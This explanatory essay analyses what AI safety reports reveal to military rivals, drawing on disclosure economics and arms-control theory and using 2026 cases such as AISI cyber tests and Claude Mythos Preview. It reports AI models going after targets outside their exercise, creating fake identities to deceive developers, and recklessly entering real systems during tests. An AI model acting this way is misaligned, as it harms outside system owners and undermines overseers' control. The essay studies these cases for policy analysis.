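# When AI safety results reveal military capability: deciding what to disclose to a rival state

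## Why a safety report is also a report on capability

An AI safety report describes what testers found when they examined an artificial intelligence model for the harm it could do and the ways it could fail. AI companies write such reports about their own models, and government institutes write them about domestic and foreign models. Most readers want reassurance that a model is safe, but a military rival reads the same report to learn what the model can do. A test of whether a model can break into a company's network, for example, also measures how useful it would be in a cyberattack. A state that shares its results with a rival, or publishes them where a rival can read them, therefore gives away information of military value, but if it withholds them, others may suspect that the results are bad.

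Two bodies of research bear on this choice. Since about 1980, economists and accounting researchers have studied when a seller or firm will reveal what it knows about its quality, and what buyers infer when it stays silent. Political scientists have studied why two states so seldom agree to the monitoring that arms limits require, even when the limits would save both of them money. Most of this work predates modern AI, but its arguments apply fairly well to it.

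### Two kinds of finding

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as finding exploitable software flaws. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine capabilities worth testing for, including cyber-offence, deception and help with acquiring weapons, and notes that most of the nine are offensive capabilities.

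A plain example is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It describes a test on AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network in every run they completed, with no human help and along routes the testers had not planted. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The article also gives reasons for caution: no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that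 normally block cyberattacks.

An allied government can take some comfort from the fact that the model was tested without safeguards, since the public gets it with safeguards on. A military planner would find the same fact worrying, because the developer's home state could presumably have the safeguards removed as well. The success rate, the hours and the dollars would then be estimates of what that state could do. The planner also learns that the ability appeared between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

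A robustness finding shows how reliably a model or its safeguards hold up under attack, unusual inputs or pressure. AISI also supplied an example of this, in September 2026. Its testers asked GPT-6 Astra to complete a cybersecurity exercise and watched whether it would go after targets outside the exercise, for instance by tampering with software that other people install (a supply-chain attack). Everything happened in simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model went after outside targets at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and that its methods included creating fake identities to deceive software developers.

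A partner wants to know this because its own ministries and companies may come to rely on the model. A planner in the rival state may discount forces that depend on the model, because an agent that wanders off its task makes an unreliable weapon. A detailed account of what triggered the behavior could also help the planner trigger it deliberately. The finding reveals some capability too, since a model that deceives developers with fake identities has at least some skill at deception. Both sides can also use results about safeguards. If testers report that one disguised request in fifty gets past a filter, a customer can better judge how far to trust it, but an attacker can work out that sending a few hundred requests will probably succeed.

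Governments already study foreign models this way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, estimated in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* that the Chinese model lagged the frontier by about eight months. CAISI and AISI together measured another Chinese model's cyber skills in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), partly by testing whether it could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI also examines robustness. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* counts security weaknesses among the possible risks to US national security. The consultancy Booz Allen is blunter in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which scores American and Chinese models on a "Cyber Weapon Index" and urges the United States to achieve "cyber overmatch".

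CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro without asking permission because the developer lets anyone download the model. A rival can't do this with a model that a company hasn't released, so the company's safety report may be the best evidence the rival can get. Shevlane and colleagues point out that dangerous-capability results often track a model's overall ability, so a competitor can learn from them that it is falling behind.

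### Why silence looks bad

Even if a state publishes nothing because reports give so much away, other states will interpret its silence. A classic argument in economics implies that they will interpret it harshly.

The argument concerns verifiable disclosure, in which the receiver can check whether a report is true, so the sender can stay silent but cannot lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a diamond seller who states a stone's weight. Anyone with a scale can check the figure, and the seller can promise in writing to take the stone back if it weighs less. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is not verifiable, because nobody can settle what "best" means.

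When disclosures can be verified, Grossman's reasoning leads to unraveling, in which every sender except the worst discloses because receivers read silence as bad news. For example, suppose a state has tested its model, whose true safety is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the receiver considers each equally likely. The state wants the receiver to think the model is as safe as possible, and it can either prove its score or say nothing.

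If every state stays silent, the receiver can only estimate a state's score by the average, (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5. States with a 3 or a 4 do better by proving their scores, so they disclose. Only the 1s and 2s are then silent, and the receiver lowers its estimate for a silent state to (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. A state with a 2 now gains by proving its score, so it discloses too. Only the 1s remain silent, so the receiver can infer that a silent state has a 1, which is the same estimate that state would get by disclosing.

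Grossman stresses that the buyer needs no past experience with the seller, since both can work through these rounds in advance. The argument also doesn't depend on there being four scores. In any silent group whose members differ in safety, the best member is safer than the group's average, which is the receiver's estimate, and so has reason to disclose. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, applies the argument to student grades spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with 3.8 or more reveal their grades, others assume that a silent student has the average of the remaining grades, 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 wants to reveal. The assumed grade then falls to 2.45, and so on down to 2.0.

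Vagueness does not help the sender either. Grossman imagines a seller who labels a closed box of apples "at least six". The buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. By the same logic, a state that certifies its model as "at least a 2" would get credit only for a 2.

Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything that matters to the purchase. If the buyer can absorb only a few pieces of data, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable one reported. This version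 may be closer to AI, where a developer can run hundreds of tests and a foreign ministry can absorb the results of only a few.

### What the argument takes for granted

Full unraveling requires that disclosure itself have no downside for the sender, and that the receiver be able to check the report, know that the sender has results, and draw the inference from silence.

Checking is harder for AI than for diamonds. A court can enforce a jeweller's guarantee, but not a state's promise about its model. The receiver would have to repeat the test, which requires access to the model or to someone it trusts who has access. Checking that a report is complete is harder still. In Milgrom's main model, the buyer can in effect confirm the statement "I have reported everything I know," which he concedes is an extreme form of verification. A foreign government might manage to confirm a test it has heard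 about, but it would struggle to confirm that there were no others.

Grossman's apple buyers also know that the seller has counted the apples. If the seller might not have counted, one with few apples could stay silent and pass for one who didn't know the number. A leading AI developer could not easily claim such ignorance about a model on public sale, though the claim is more believable for one particular test, or for a military model that outsiders barely know about. Smith suggests as a rule of thumb that when a firm's managers clearly have the information, they are more likely to be silent because of the cost of disclosing it.

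The receiver's reasoning also matters. Milgrom notes that his game has another solution, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman tells the buyer nothing useful. He sets it aside as unnatural because a buyer would be unlikely to ignore precise information relevant to the purchase. Governments can make a more ordinary mistake and never ask why a report is missing.

Any of these three conditions can fail. The condition that disclosure is free fails almost by definition in a military rivalry, because the rival reads the report too. For example, on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Defenders need to know that the weaknesses exist so that they can move faster to newer standards that do not share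 them, but attackers would want to know how to exploit them. The two companies promptly told the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and withheld both their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Milgrom's skeptical buyer would assume that the missing details were the worst possible news. But the companies may instead have withheld them because they would be useful to a hostile intelligence service, and a reader cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

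Accounting researchers use the term "proprietary cost" for the loss a sender suffers when a rival uses what the sender disclosed. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of the field, calls it "arguably the most compelling" of the costs that can keep information hidden, and an earlier model by Verrecchia shows how it can stop the unraveling partway. In the example with four scores, a state with a 2 gained only half a point by disclosing its score, so even a modest proprietary cost could keep it quiet.

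Arms control scholars describe a related difficulty, the transparency-security tradeoff, in which information that proves compliance also gives the other side a military advantage. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the rarity of arms control to this tradeoff. Coe and Vaynman observe that voluntary reports can create the same problem as on-site inspections, because the other side can infer things that the reports leave out.

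Both ideas concern the military usefulness of what a state reveals, but they apply to different decisions. Proprietary cost explains why a state withholds a report. The state can weigh each finding separately, and when revealing one would do it too much harm, it stays silent and accepts the suspicion. The tradeoff explains why two states may never sign an agreement that requires reports. Once a state has signed, it can no longer reveal only the findings that are safe to share, because the other side needs enough information to catch cheating, and silence would itself count as a breach. If the reports that would satisfy the other side would also leave the state dangerously exposed, it does better to refuse to sign, even when both sides would have gained from the limits themselves.

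## Sorting findings by what a rival learns and can do with it

A state needs to assess each finding in a safety report separately, because disclosing some can do much more harm than disclosing others. In April 2026 Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at cyberattack. The report was 244 pages long, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and ranged from cyber tests to examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's own researchers. For each item, the state needs to ask what a rival would learn that it doesn't already know, and whether the rival could act on it. If the rival already knows the item, or could do nothing with it, sharing it does little harm.

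### What each item gives away

The table applies both questions to items that safety reports commonly contain.

| Item | Strength or weakness | What a rival learns | What a rival can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability exists | Strength | Current methods can produce it | Fund its own attempt; protect likely targets |
| Measured level (success rate, time, cost) | Strength | How far ahead or behind it is | Set a goal for its own models; decide how urgent defence is |
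| Elicitation method (how testers got the model to show the most it can do) | Strength | How to get more out of a model | Use the method on its own models or on any it can download |
| Test set | Both | What the tester fears, and sometimes what the tester knows about weapons or networks | Train models on the tasks, either to gain the skill or to pass the test |
| Known failures and weak safeguards | Weakness | Where the model goes wrong and which protections give way | Trigger the failure, or get past the safeguards and use the model |
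| Dates of tests and releases | Usually strength | How fast the sender is improving | Forecast the next model; time its own work |
| Incidents | Both | How the model behaves outside a test, and how well its developer contains it | Look for the same gap elsewhere; discount forces that rely on the model |

Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that publishing even the bare result of a test could be hazardous, because it might spur new weapons programmes. They recalled a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Similarly, a defence ministry that doubts whether AI can attack a network unaided may not want to pay for the attempt, and a foreign report that a model has done it removes much of the doubt. Shevlane and colleagues also urged caution about publishing test sets, since another developer could train its models on the same tasks,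 and elicitation techniques, especially those that took creativity or long experimentation to find.

An elicitation technique can be so simple that anyone who reads about it can use it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which made models much better at many tasks. Even a test shared without any technique gives a rival a measure it can use to guide the training of its own models. Tests in sensitive fields may also expose other secrets. To estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's networks, researchers may need detailed knowledge of those networks, which few governments would share with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues see less danger in sharing the software that runs tests, such as AISI's Inspect, or in working together on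 tests for false or biased output.

The risk of sharing an item also depends on when the state shares it. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts items for a friendlier audience, the international network of government AI safety institutes, where one of the main worries is a leak. Thurnherr would share evaluation standards and definitions of an AI incident by default, and would decide case by case on detailed evaluation methods. Thurnherr puts the results of pre-release tests in the most guarded category until the model is released, then moves them to the case-by-case category, presumably in part because a competitor can test a public model for itself. A state that reports directly to a rival should be at least this careful, because the rival will certainly have the information.

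### Strengths to match, weaknesses to exploit

When a rival learns of a strength, it can try to match it or protect itself against it, but either usually takes time. It may be able to exploit a weakness immediately, and can keep doing so until the disclosing state repairs it. The state should therefore estimate how long the rival would need to respond to a strength, and how long its own developers would need to repair a weakness. Reporting a weakness does much less harm after the repair. Waiting to report a strength helps only if the rival is catching up anyway or the state has moved on to something better.

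A failed safeguard is hard to classify because it is a weakness in the sender's product that can also give a rival access to the sender's strength. A rival that gets past the filters on a public model can use its capabilities without building a model of its own.

This is why some good advice for companies works badly for states. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that AI developers who are afraid of tipping off competitors could emphasize alignment results, which concern whether a model behaves as intended, and say less about capability. That seems sensible for companies competing for customers, but a state that did this with a military rival might end up showing the rival its weaknesses instead of hinting at its strength.

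### What a rival can infer

Some findings measure a capability directly, such as a success rate of 12 out of 12. A rival can also infer capability from findings that don't measure it, because advanced projects are more likely to produce certain findings.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a foreign project has reached an advanced stage. It believes that testers would find a certain hazard in 60% of advanced projects and in 20% of the others. Out of 100 such projects, 30 would be advanced, and 18 of those would show the hazard, as would 14 of the remaining 70. If the project proves that it has found the hazard, without disclosing a score or a method, the rival's estimate of the chance that it is advanced rises from 30% to 18/(18 + 14), or about 56%.

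The calculation assumes that every project that finds the hazard reports it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), which models how a competitor responds to a proven hazard, argues that advanced laboratories hold back more often, so a careful rival would raise its estimate by less. As a real case of a competitor acting on very little information, Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting a concentrated effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Deleting the numbers from a report therefore removes what a rival learns directly but may leave much of what it can infer.

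### When showing a capability deters

A state may want its rival to know about a strength despite the risk of how the rival will respond, because a rival won't be deterred by a strength it doesn't know about. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, *International Security*, 2020) examines when this gain is worth the risk.

Green and Long study clandestine capabilities, which depend on secrecy to work. A new tank still works after the enemy has heard of it, but a cyberattack may not, because it relies on a software flaw that the enemy can fix. Much of the earlier scholarship held that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long argue that states in a long peacetime competition sometimes do have reason to reveal them, depending on how unique the capability is and how well the adversary is likely to respond.

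In International Security's podcast interview *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long says a state can freely reveal a capability if it has other ways to do the same job and the adversary would need years to counter it. If the capability is irreplaceable and easy to counter, the state should keep it secret indefinitely. The choice takes more judgment when a capability is irreplaceable but hard to counter, or replaceable but easy to counter.

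Long adds that revealing a capability in a crisis has limited use unless the state can lock in its gains. The adversary can back down, repair the vulnerabilities it has learned about, and reopen the dispute two years later. In a major war, the state simply uses the capability.

Their main case is American anti-submarine warfare. In the 1960s the United States could track the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. American officials believed that tracking gave them a warning of major war that would be hard to get any other way, and that the Soviets could counter it fairly easily if they found out. The United States kept the ability secret until John Walker and other spies in the US Navy gave it away. The Soviet Union then built missiles with much longer range and moved its submarines closer to home, where it could protect them. The United States took years to recover part of the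 ability. In the 1980s its admirals spoke about it quite openly, including to Congress, because they had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines however much they knew. A former policymaker told the researchers that the aim was to convince the Soviets that the challenge was too great to overcome.

The Walker leak is valuable evidence because it shows what a rival did after learning of a fragile capability that the owner had wanted to hide. But it may not explain the whole Soviet response. Holmes (2020), reviewing the article in *Article Review 145*, writes that longer-range missiles let the Soviets indulge a longstanding preference for defence. Long, a political scientist, thinks the openness of the 1980s was fairly effective, but that is a judgment about Soviet motives, which are hard to check.

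*Invisible Doomsday Machines*, an earlier essay by Green and Long (2017), gives shorter cases. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the vulnerabilities easily, and the Americans kept them secret. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration exposed Soviet lies about the attack by revealing that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications. The interception was useful but not unique, and changing the communications would have been expensive for the Soviets.

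The United States let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked, but apparently managed to hide how by feeding them false information. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Holmes concludes that, in general, a state can reveal what a weapon does and withhold the technical data. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken points out that a state can also use partial disclosure to provoke a rival into spending money on defences against something it only partly understands.

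For AI, this suggests separating a particular software flaw from the ability to find flaws. One update can remove a flaw, so a state that hopes to use it has good reason to hide it. The ability to find flaws survives any single update, so a state can demonstrate it without losing it, and doing so may even deter an attacker who expects retaliation.

But if the submarine strategy worked, it was because the Soviets could not quickly copy the American advantage. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were only months behind, and a rival that close may well see a demonstration of strength as a reason to hurry.

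### Claude Mythos Preview, item by item

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). A draft leaked eleven days earlier had already revealed the model's existence and described it as the most powerful the company had developed, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity*. The announcement added that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, almost entirely without human steering.

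Anthropic published the measured level too. *Overview*, a summary of the company's report on the model, gives success rates of 84% for the model and 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from the policy institute IAPS. A rival could combine the scores and dates to see how much the company's best model had improved in about two months.

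Anthropic published technical details of three flaws that software maintainers had already fixed, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. It withheld the details of the unfixed flaws, which made up over 99% of the total. For many of these, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of the withheld details. Readers can't recover the text from the code, but once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written it by April. Anthropic also kept the model off general sale and gave about 50 organisations access to it for defensive work.

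This division fits Green and Long's reasoning fairly well, since Anthropic showed the durable ability and hid the fragile flaws. But Anthropic hid the flaws only until the maintainers could fix them, not to use them as an intelligence service would. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Linux, where Mythos Preview found a way to take complete control of a machine, runs most of the world's servers, so a rival state also gains from the repairs. A government that had hoped to use some of these flaws would see the repairs as a loss.

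By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it or about 45 days after a fix appears, whichever comes first. Anthropic pointed out that published flaws therefore lag behind what the newest models can do. A rival that judged American capability by counting published flaws would underestimate it.

The public reactions came mostly from competitors and from the United States. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and soon afterwards OpenAI expanded a programme that gives vetted users access to its cyber tools. Ding, who reports both, notes that the programme had existed since February and cautions that we cannot tell from public records whether Anthropic's news changed OpenAI's release schedule. IAPS urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk. The US government had been in talks with Anthropic about the model's offensive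 and defensive abilities, and worked with the company before Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June. A rival government would have made its decisions in secret, so the episode offers little evidence on whether such a government would speed up.

The Mythos case does show how briefly a capability can stay unique. On 8 June, two months after the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that some open-source models were already finding bugs at a similar level. That is probably too soon for the announcement to have caused this, and the other developers were presumably close behind already.

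### The incidents of summer 2026

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported what a model could do in tests. Between 30 July and 9 September, it reported four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed a similar incident involving one of its models. Google also confirmed a similar incident.

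A rival could learn from these disclosures how capable a model is. AISI ran its cyber-range tests on undefended simulated networks, which left doubt about how well the skill would carry over to real ones. Entry into a real system removes some of that doubt, and removes more if the owner had protected the system well. A developer can reasonably leave out how well it was protected.

The disclosures also revealed two weaknesses, one easier to fix than the other. The easier one is the setup error, which a developer can correct quickly. A rival then gains little from knowing about it, while other developers can check their own tests for the same mistake. The other weakness is the models' behaviour. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Developers may need much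 longer to train away this behaviour. Meanwhile, a rival might use what it has learned by treating such models as less reliable when it estimates enemy forces, or by trying to confuse them about what is real.

Incidents of this kind are harder to hide than a test score, because the owners of the systems may notice the intrusion and say so. The owners also need to know about it so they can clean up. The state or company therefore has more control over how much detail is released than over whether the incident becomes public. Thurnherr puts detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies in the most guarded category, since they could show thieves where the companies are vulnerable, but says less detailed reports might be shareable. Thurnherr is writing about attacks on the companies, but the same reasoning applies to a report that describes a company's faulty test setup.

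Anthropic kept publishing capability results after the incidents. In its later report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it said that the disclosures had increased its uncertainty and also called the two models its strongest yet at cyber tasks. An ally would want both statements, but a rival would learn from them that Anthropic was less sure of the behaviour of its most capable models.

### Sorting errors

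A rival can use a score to decide what to fund even if no method comes with it, so the lack of a method is not enough reason to clear a score for release. Thurnherr warns that leaked results could guide competitors towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising, and the jump in the Firefox score might do this.

A flaw can still be useful to a rival after someone has fixed it. Axios notes that most cyberattacks exploit known flaws that organisations have not yet patched, often because they must test an update before installing it. An attacker can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. Given 18 security patches for Firefox, Mythos built eight working exploits, and its exploits for Windows cost roughly $2,000 each. Once a fix is published, a rival with a comparable model may be able to build an exploit and attack those who haven't yet installed the fix.

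Reviewers who approve items one at a time can also miss what the items reveal together. A score and a release date may each look harmless, but a rival can use two scores and their release dates to calculate a rate of progress. If a developer publishes a separate hash for every flaw it is withholding, a rival can count the flaws.

The opposite mistake is to guard something the rival already has or can easily get. Officials may do this because they sorted an item correctly months ago and never reviewed it. In April, Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws was rare enough that a government might have argued for keeping it secret. By June, open-source models were finding bugs at a similar level, so secrecy would have protected little and still raised suspicion.

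## Predicting how silence will be read when disclosure is costly

When a state withholds a finding, how suspicious others become depends on how much they think disclosure would have harmed it. If disclosure would do no harm, they could follow the unraveling argument and assume the worst. If a rival could benefit from the report, that could also explain the silence, so others should judge the state less harshly. Verrecchia worked out how much less harshly in a 1983 model. Applying his model here requires assuming that others know the state has tested its AI model, so it cannot claim to have no results, and that they can check whatever it reports.

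### When a report is worth its cost

In the original model, a manager knows something about a company's value, and investors set the share price according to what the manager reveals. Revealing anything lowers the company's value by a fixed proprietary cost, whatever the news. Zhu (2015) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure* that investors who see no report cannot tell whether the manager has bad news or good news that isn't good enough to justify the cost.

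A simpler version fits the case of a state. Suppose its model's safety, x, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the state wants others to believe that x is high. Let c be the proprietary cost of a report, measured on the same scale, so that a cost of 0.1 hurts the state as much as a 0.1 drop in others' estimate of x. The state ends up with x − c if it discloses, and with s, the safety that others attribute to silent states' models, if it stays silent. It therefore discloses when x − c is greater than s, which means when x is above the threshold T = s + c.

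Others can work out this threshold too. Silent states have safety values spread evenly from 0 to T, so their average, s, is T/2. Substituting this into the formula gives T = T/2 + c, so T = 2c and s = c. Others therefore attribute a safety value of c to a silent state.

| Cost of disclosure | Who discloses | Share of states silent | Safety others attribute to a silent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone above 0 | None | 0 |
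| 0.1 | States above 0.2 | One fifth | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | States above 0.6 | Three fifths | 0.3 |
| 0.5 or more | Nobody | All | 0.5 |

Suppose disclosure loses a state 0.3 to its rival, and every state starts out silent, so others attribute a score of 0.5 to each. States above 0.8 gain by disclosing. The average score of the states still silent then falls to 0.4, so states above 0.7 disclose, then states above 0.65, with each round adding half as many as the one before. The threshold settles at 0.6, where a state would gain 0.3 in reputation by proving its score but lose 0.3 to its rival, so it has no reason to disclose.

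Silence is still bad news in this example, since the average safety is 0.3 among silent states and 0.5 among all states. But it no longer implies the worst possible result, because some fairly safe states now stay silent too. An ally deciding whether to rely on a silent state's model should also consider the range, since at a disclosure cost of 0.3 the true safety value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6.

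Verrecchia's original model uses a bell curve with no upper limit, so some news is always good enough to reveal. Its other conclusions are the same. Zhu shows that any positive cost produces exactly one threshold, that the threshold rises with the cost, and that a cost of zero brings back full disclosure. When results have an upper limit, Smith's general rule is that complete silence requires a cost at least as large as the gap between the best possible result and the average one, which is 1 − 0.5 in the example.

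Zhu also notes that a proprietary cost can shrink over time, which lowers the threshold for disclosure. Suppose the cost falls from 0.3 to 0.1 because the rival has caught up. States with safety levels between 0.2 and 0.6 now gain by disclosing, and others will expect them to. A state that stays silent should expect others to lower their estimate of its safety from 0.3 to 0.1, even though its model is as safe as before. A government hiding an ability like Mythos Preview's would have lost its believable reason for silence within about two months.

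Smith and Verrecchia both note that a firm would do better to promise, before it knows its results, never to disclose them. Others' estimates average 0.5 across all states whether or not some states report, so reporting only adds its cost. At a cost of 0.3, two fifths of states report, for an average loss of 0.12 across all states. A government could avoid this loss by adopting a policy of never publishing test results, and if everyone believed the policy, others could infer nothing from its silence. The policy would be hard to keep, because a state that then scored 0.95 would gain 0.15 by breaking its promise, and others know this. Its allies would also learn nothing about the safety of its models, and they may not accept that.

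### What silence reveals about capability

A single fixed cost is unrealistic for AI, because a state with a highly capable model gives away more in a report. In an illustrative example, half of states have highly capable models and face a disclosure cost of 0.3, while the other half face a cost of 0.1. Safety in this example is unrelated to capability, and others cannot tell which kind of state they are dealing with.

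They must therefore attribute the same safety, s, to every silent state. Highly capable states disclose above s + 0.3 and the others above s + 0.1. The average safety of all the silent states has to equal s, which gives

s = [(s + 0.3)² + (s + 0.1)²] / 2[(s + 0.3) + (s + 0.1)].

Multiplying this out gives s² = 0.05, so s is about 0.22 and the thresholds are about 0.52 and 0.32. Out of 1,000 states, about 262 of the 500 highly capable ones stay silent, as do about 162 of the other 500. A silent state is therefore highly capable with probability 262/424, or about 0.62.

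So a state that stays silent to hide its capability still raises the rival's estimate that it is highly capable, from 50% to 62%. Silence changes the estimate most when the rival is unsure. If the rival already put the chance at 90%, the same calculation would raise it only to about 93%. The calculation also assumes that safety and capability are unrelated. If highly capable models tend to be less safe, highly capable states will be silent more often, and their silence will be stronger evidence of capability.

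In this calculation, a state with little to hide gains when others cannot distinguish it from highly capable states. If all states faced a cost of 0.1, others would attribute a safety of only 0.1 to a silent one. When the two kinds of state are mixed, they attribute 0.22. A state with little to hide therefore has a reason to claim military secrecy whether or not it has any secrets worth keeping. A highly capable state loses, because others would attribute 0.3 to its silence if they could identify it as highly capable. It would like to convince its allies that its secrets are real, but the same evidence may also convince its rival.

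A report that covers only safety can still reveal capability. In the example, a state that proves a safety score of 0.4 must be one of the less capable ones, because a highly capable state with that score would have said nothing. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) presents a theory of managers who hold both kinds of information, and defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's future cash flows. Verrecchia observes in a survey that a firm may also withhold harmless information if it is connected to the harmful kind. For example, a state might withhold its model's score on factual accuracy because models that score well also tend to be good at cyberattack. An ally who notices the missing score should be slow to conclude that the model did badly on the test.

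### If the rival reacts to silence

In the calculation so far, the rival draws a conclusion from silence but doesn't act on it. Suppose instead that the rival speeds up its own work whenever a state stays silent, and that the silent state loses 0.05 as a result. The direct loss from disclosing is now only 0.25 or 0.05 greater than the loss from staying silent. The safety that others attribute to a silent state falls to about 0.18, the thresholds fall to about 0.43 and 0.23, and the chance that a silent state is highly capable rises to about 65%. That gives the rival more reason to react, which makes silence even less attractive. Once the loss from the rival's reaction reaches 0.2, every less capable state discloses, so any state that stays silent must be highly capable.

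The proprietary cost is therefore only the difference between the harm the rival does after a report and the harm it does after silence. In one model from Verrecchia's survey, where nothing else makes disclosure costly, two companies sell the same product and one of them knows how strong demand will be. It wants investors to know when demand is strong, but its competitor would then produce more and push down the price. The informed company discloses everything, even though it would have done better by committing in advance to disclose nothing. If it stays silent, its competitor assumes that demand is weak and plans accordingly. A company with slightly better news than its competitor assumes would therefore gain more from the higher share price by revealing it than it would lose from the competitor's slightly larger response.

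A state's position is probably somewhere between this model and the one with a fixed cost. A rival that responds to silence by spending more still lacks the test methods, scores and known failures that a report might have contained, so withholding them protects the state however the rival interprets the silence. If the state was only trying to hide that it is ahead, and the rival has already concluded that it is, silence protects very little and the state still loses its allies' trust.

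### When the rival's choice sets the cost

Wagenhofer's 1990 disclosure model includes a firm and an opponent that decides whether to act against it. Good news raises the firm's share price but also makes the opponent more likely to hurt the firm, for example by entering its market. In some equilibria (outcomes in which nobody gains by changing course alone), the firm discloses only moderate results, as Smith notes in a summary. It hides bad results to protect its share price and the best results to avoid provoking the opponent.

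This can happen with the four scores used earlier to explain unraveling. Here the score measures a model's overall quality, which impresses allies and alarms the rival. The rival starts a crash programme only if it believes the score is above 3.5, and the programme takes 2 points from the state. A state that scores 4 and discloses it is left with 2.

Suppose that states with a 1, a 2 or a 4 all stay silent. Observers then assume that each has the average, about 2.3, which is too low to set off the crash programme. The state with a 4 prefers 2.3 to the 2 it would get by disclosing. States with a 1 or a 2 are also better off silent, but the state with a 3 is better off disclosing. Only the second-best state reports, so a silent state may have the best model or one of the two worst.

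But with the same numbers, everyone might disclose. If others treat silence as proof of a 1, the state with a 4 does better to disclose and accept the crash programme, because 2 is better than 1. The outcome depends on what receivers expect, so a state can't use its own costs alone to predict how its silence will be read. It also has to look at how allies and rivals have interpreted earlier silences, both its own and other countries'.

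Smith describes a related model by Darrough and Stoughton in which a firm wants to keep a newcomer out of its market. When the newcomer will probably enter anyway, the firm gains nothing by hiding good news from it, so it discloses everything. The firm has more reason to stay silent when its report could decide whether the newcomer enters. By the same reasoning, a state whose rival is already working as fast as it can has less to fear from the rival's reaction to a disclosure, though it still has to protect its methods.

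A report can also discourage a rival. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* models a company that has found a cheaper way to make its product. A competitor that learns of the innovation becomes less ambitious because its opponent is more efficient, but it may also copy part of the innovation and become more efficient itself. If discouragement is the stronger effect, a state benefits from disclosing a strength, and one that keeps quiet will again look as if it has nothing good to report. For this reason, Smith warns against treating the proprietary cost as a constant, and adds that when models include the competitor's reaction, the results vary greatly with the assumptions.

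### When doubt is useful in itself

In the business models, silence results from the cost of a report. Military theorists have found that a state can also benefit from the doubt that silence creates. This benefit raises the threshold for disclosure, just as a higher cost would. If a report costs a state 0.3 and doubt is worth another 0.1, the state behaves as if the cost were 0.4. It discloses only when safety is above 0.8, and if it stays silent, others estimate safety at 0.4.

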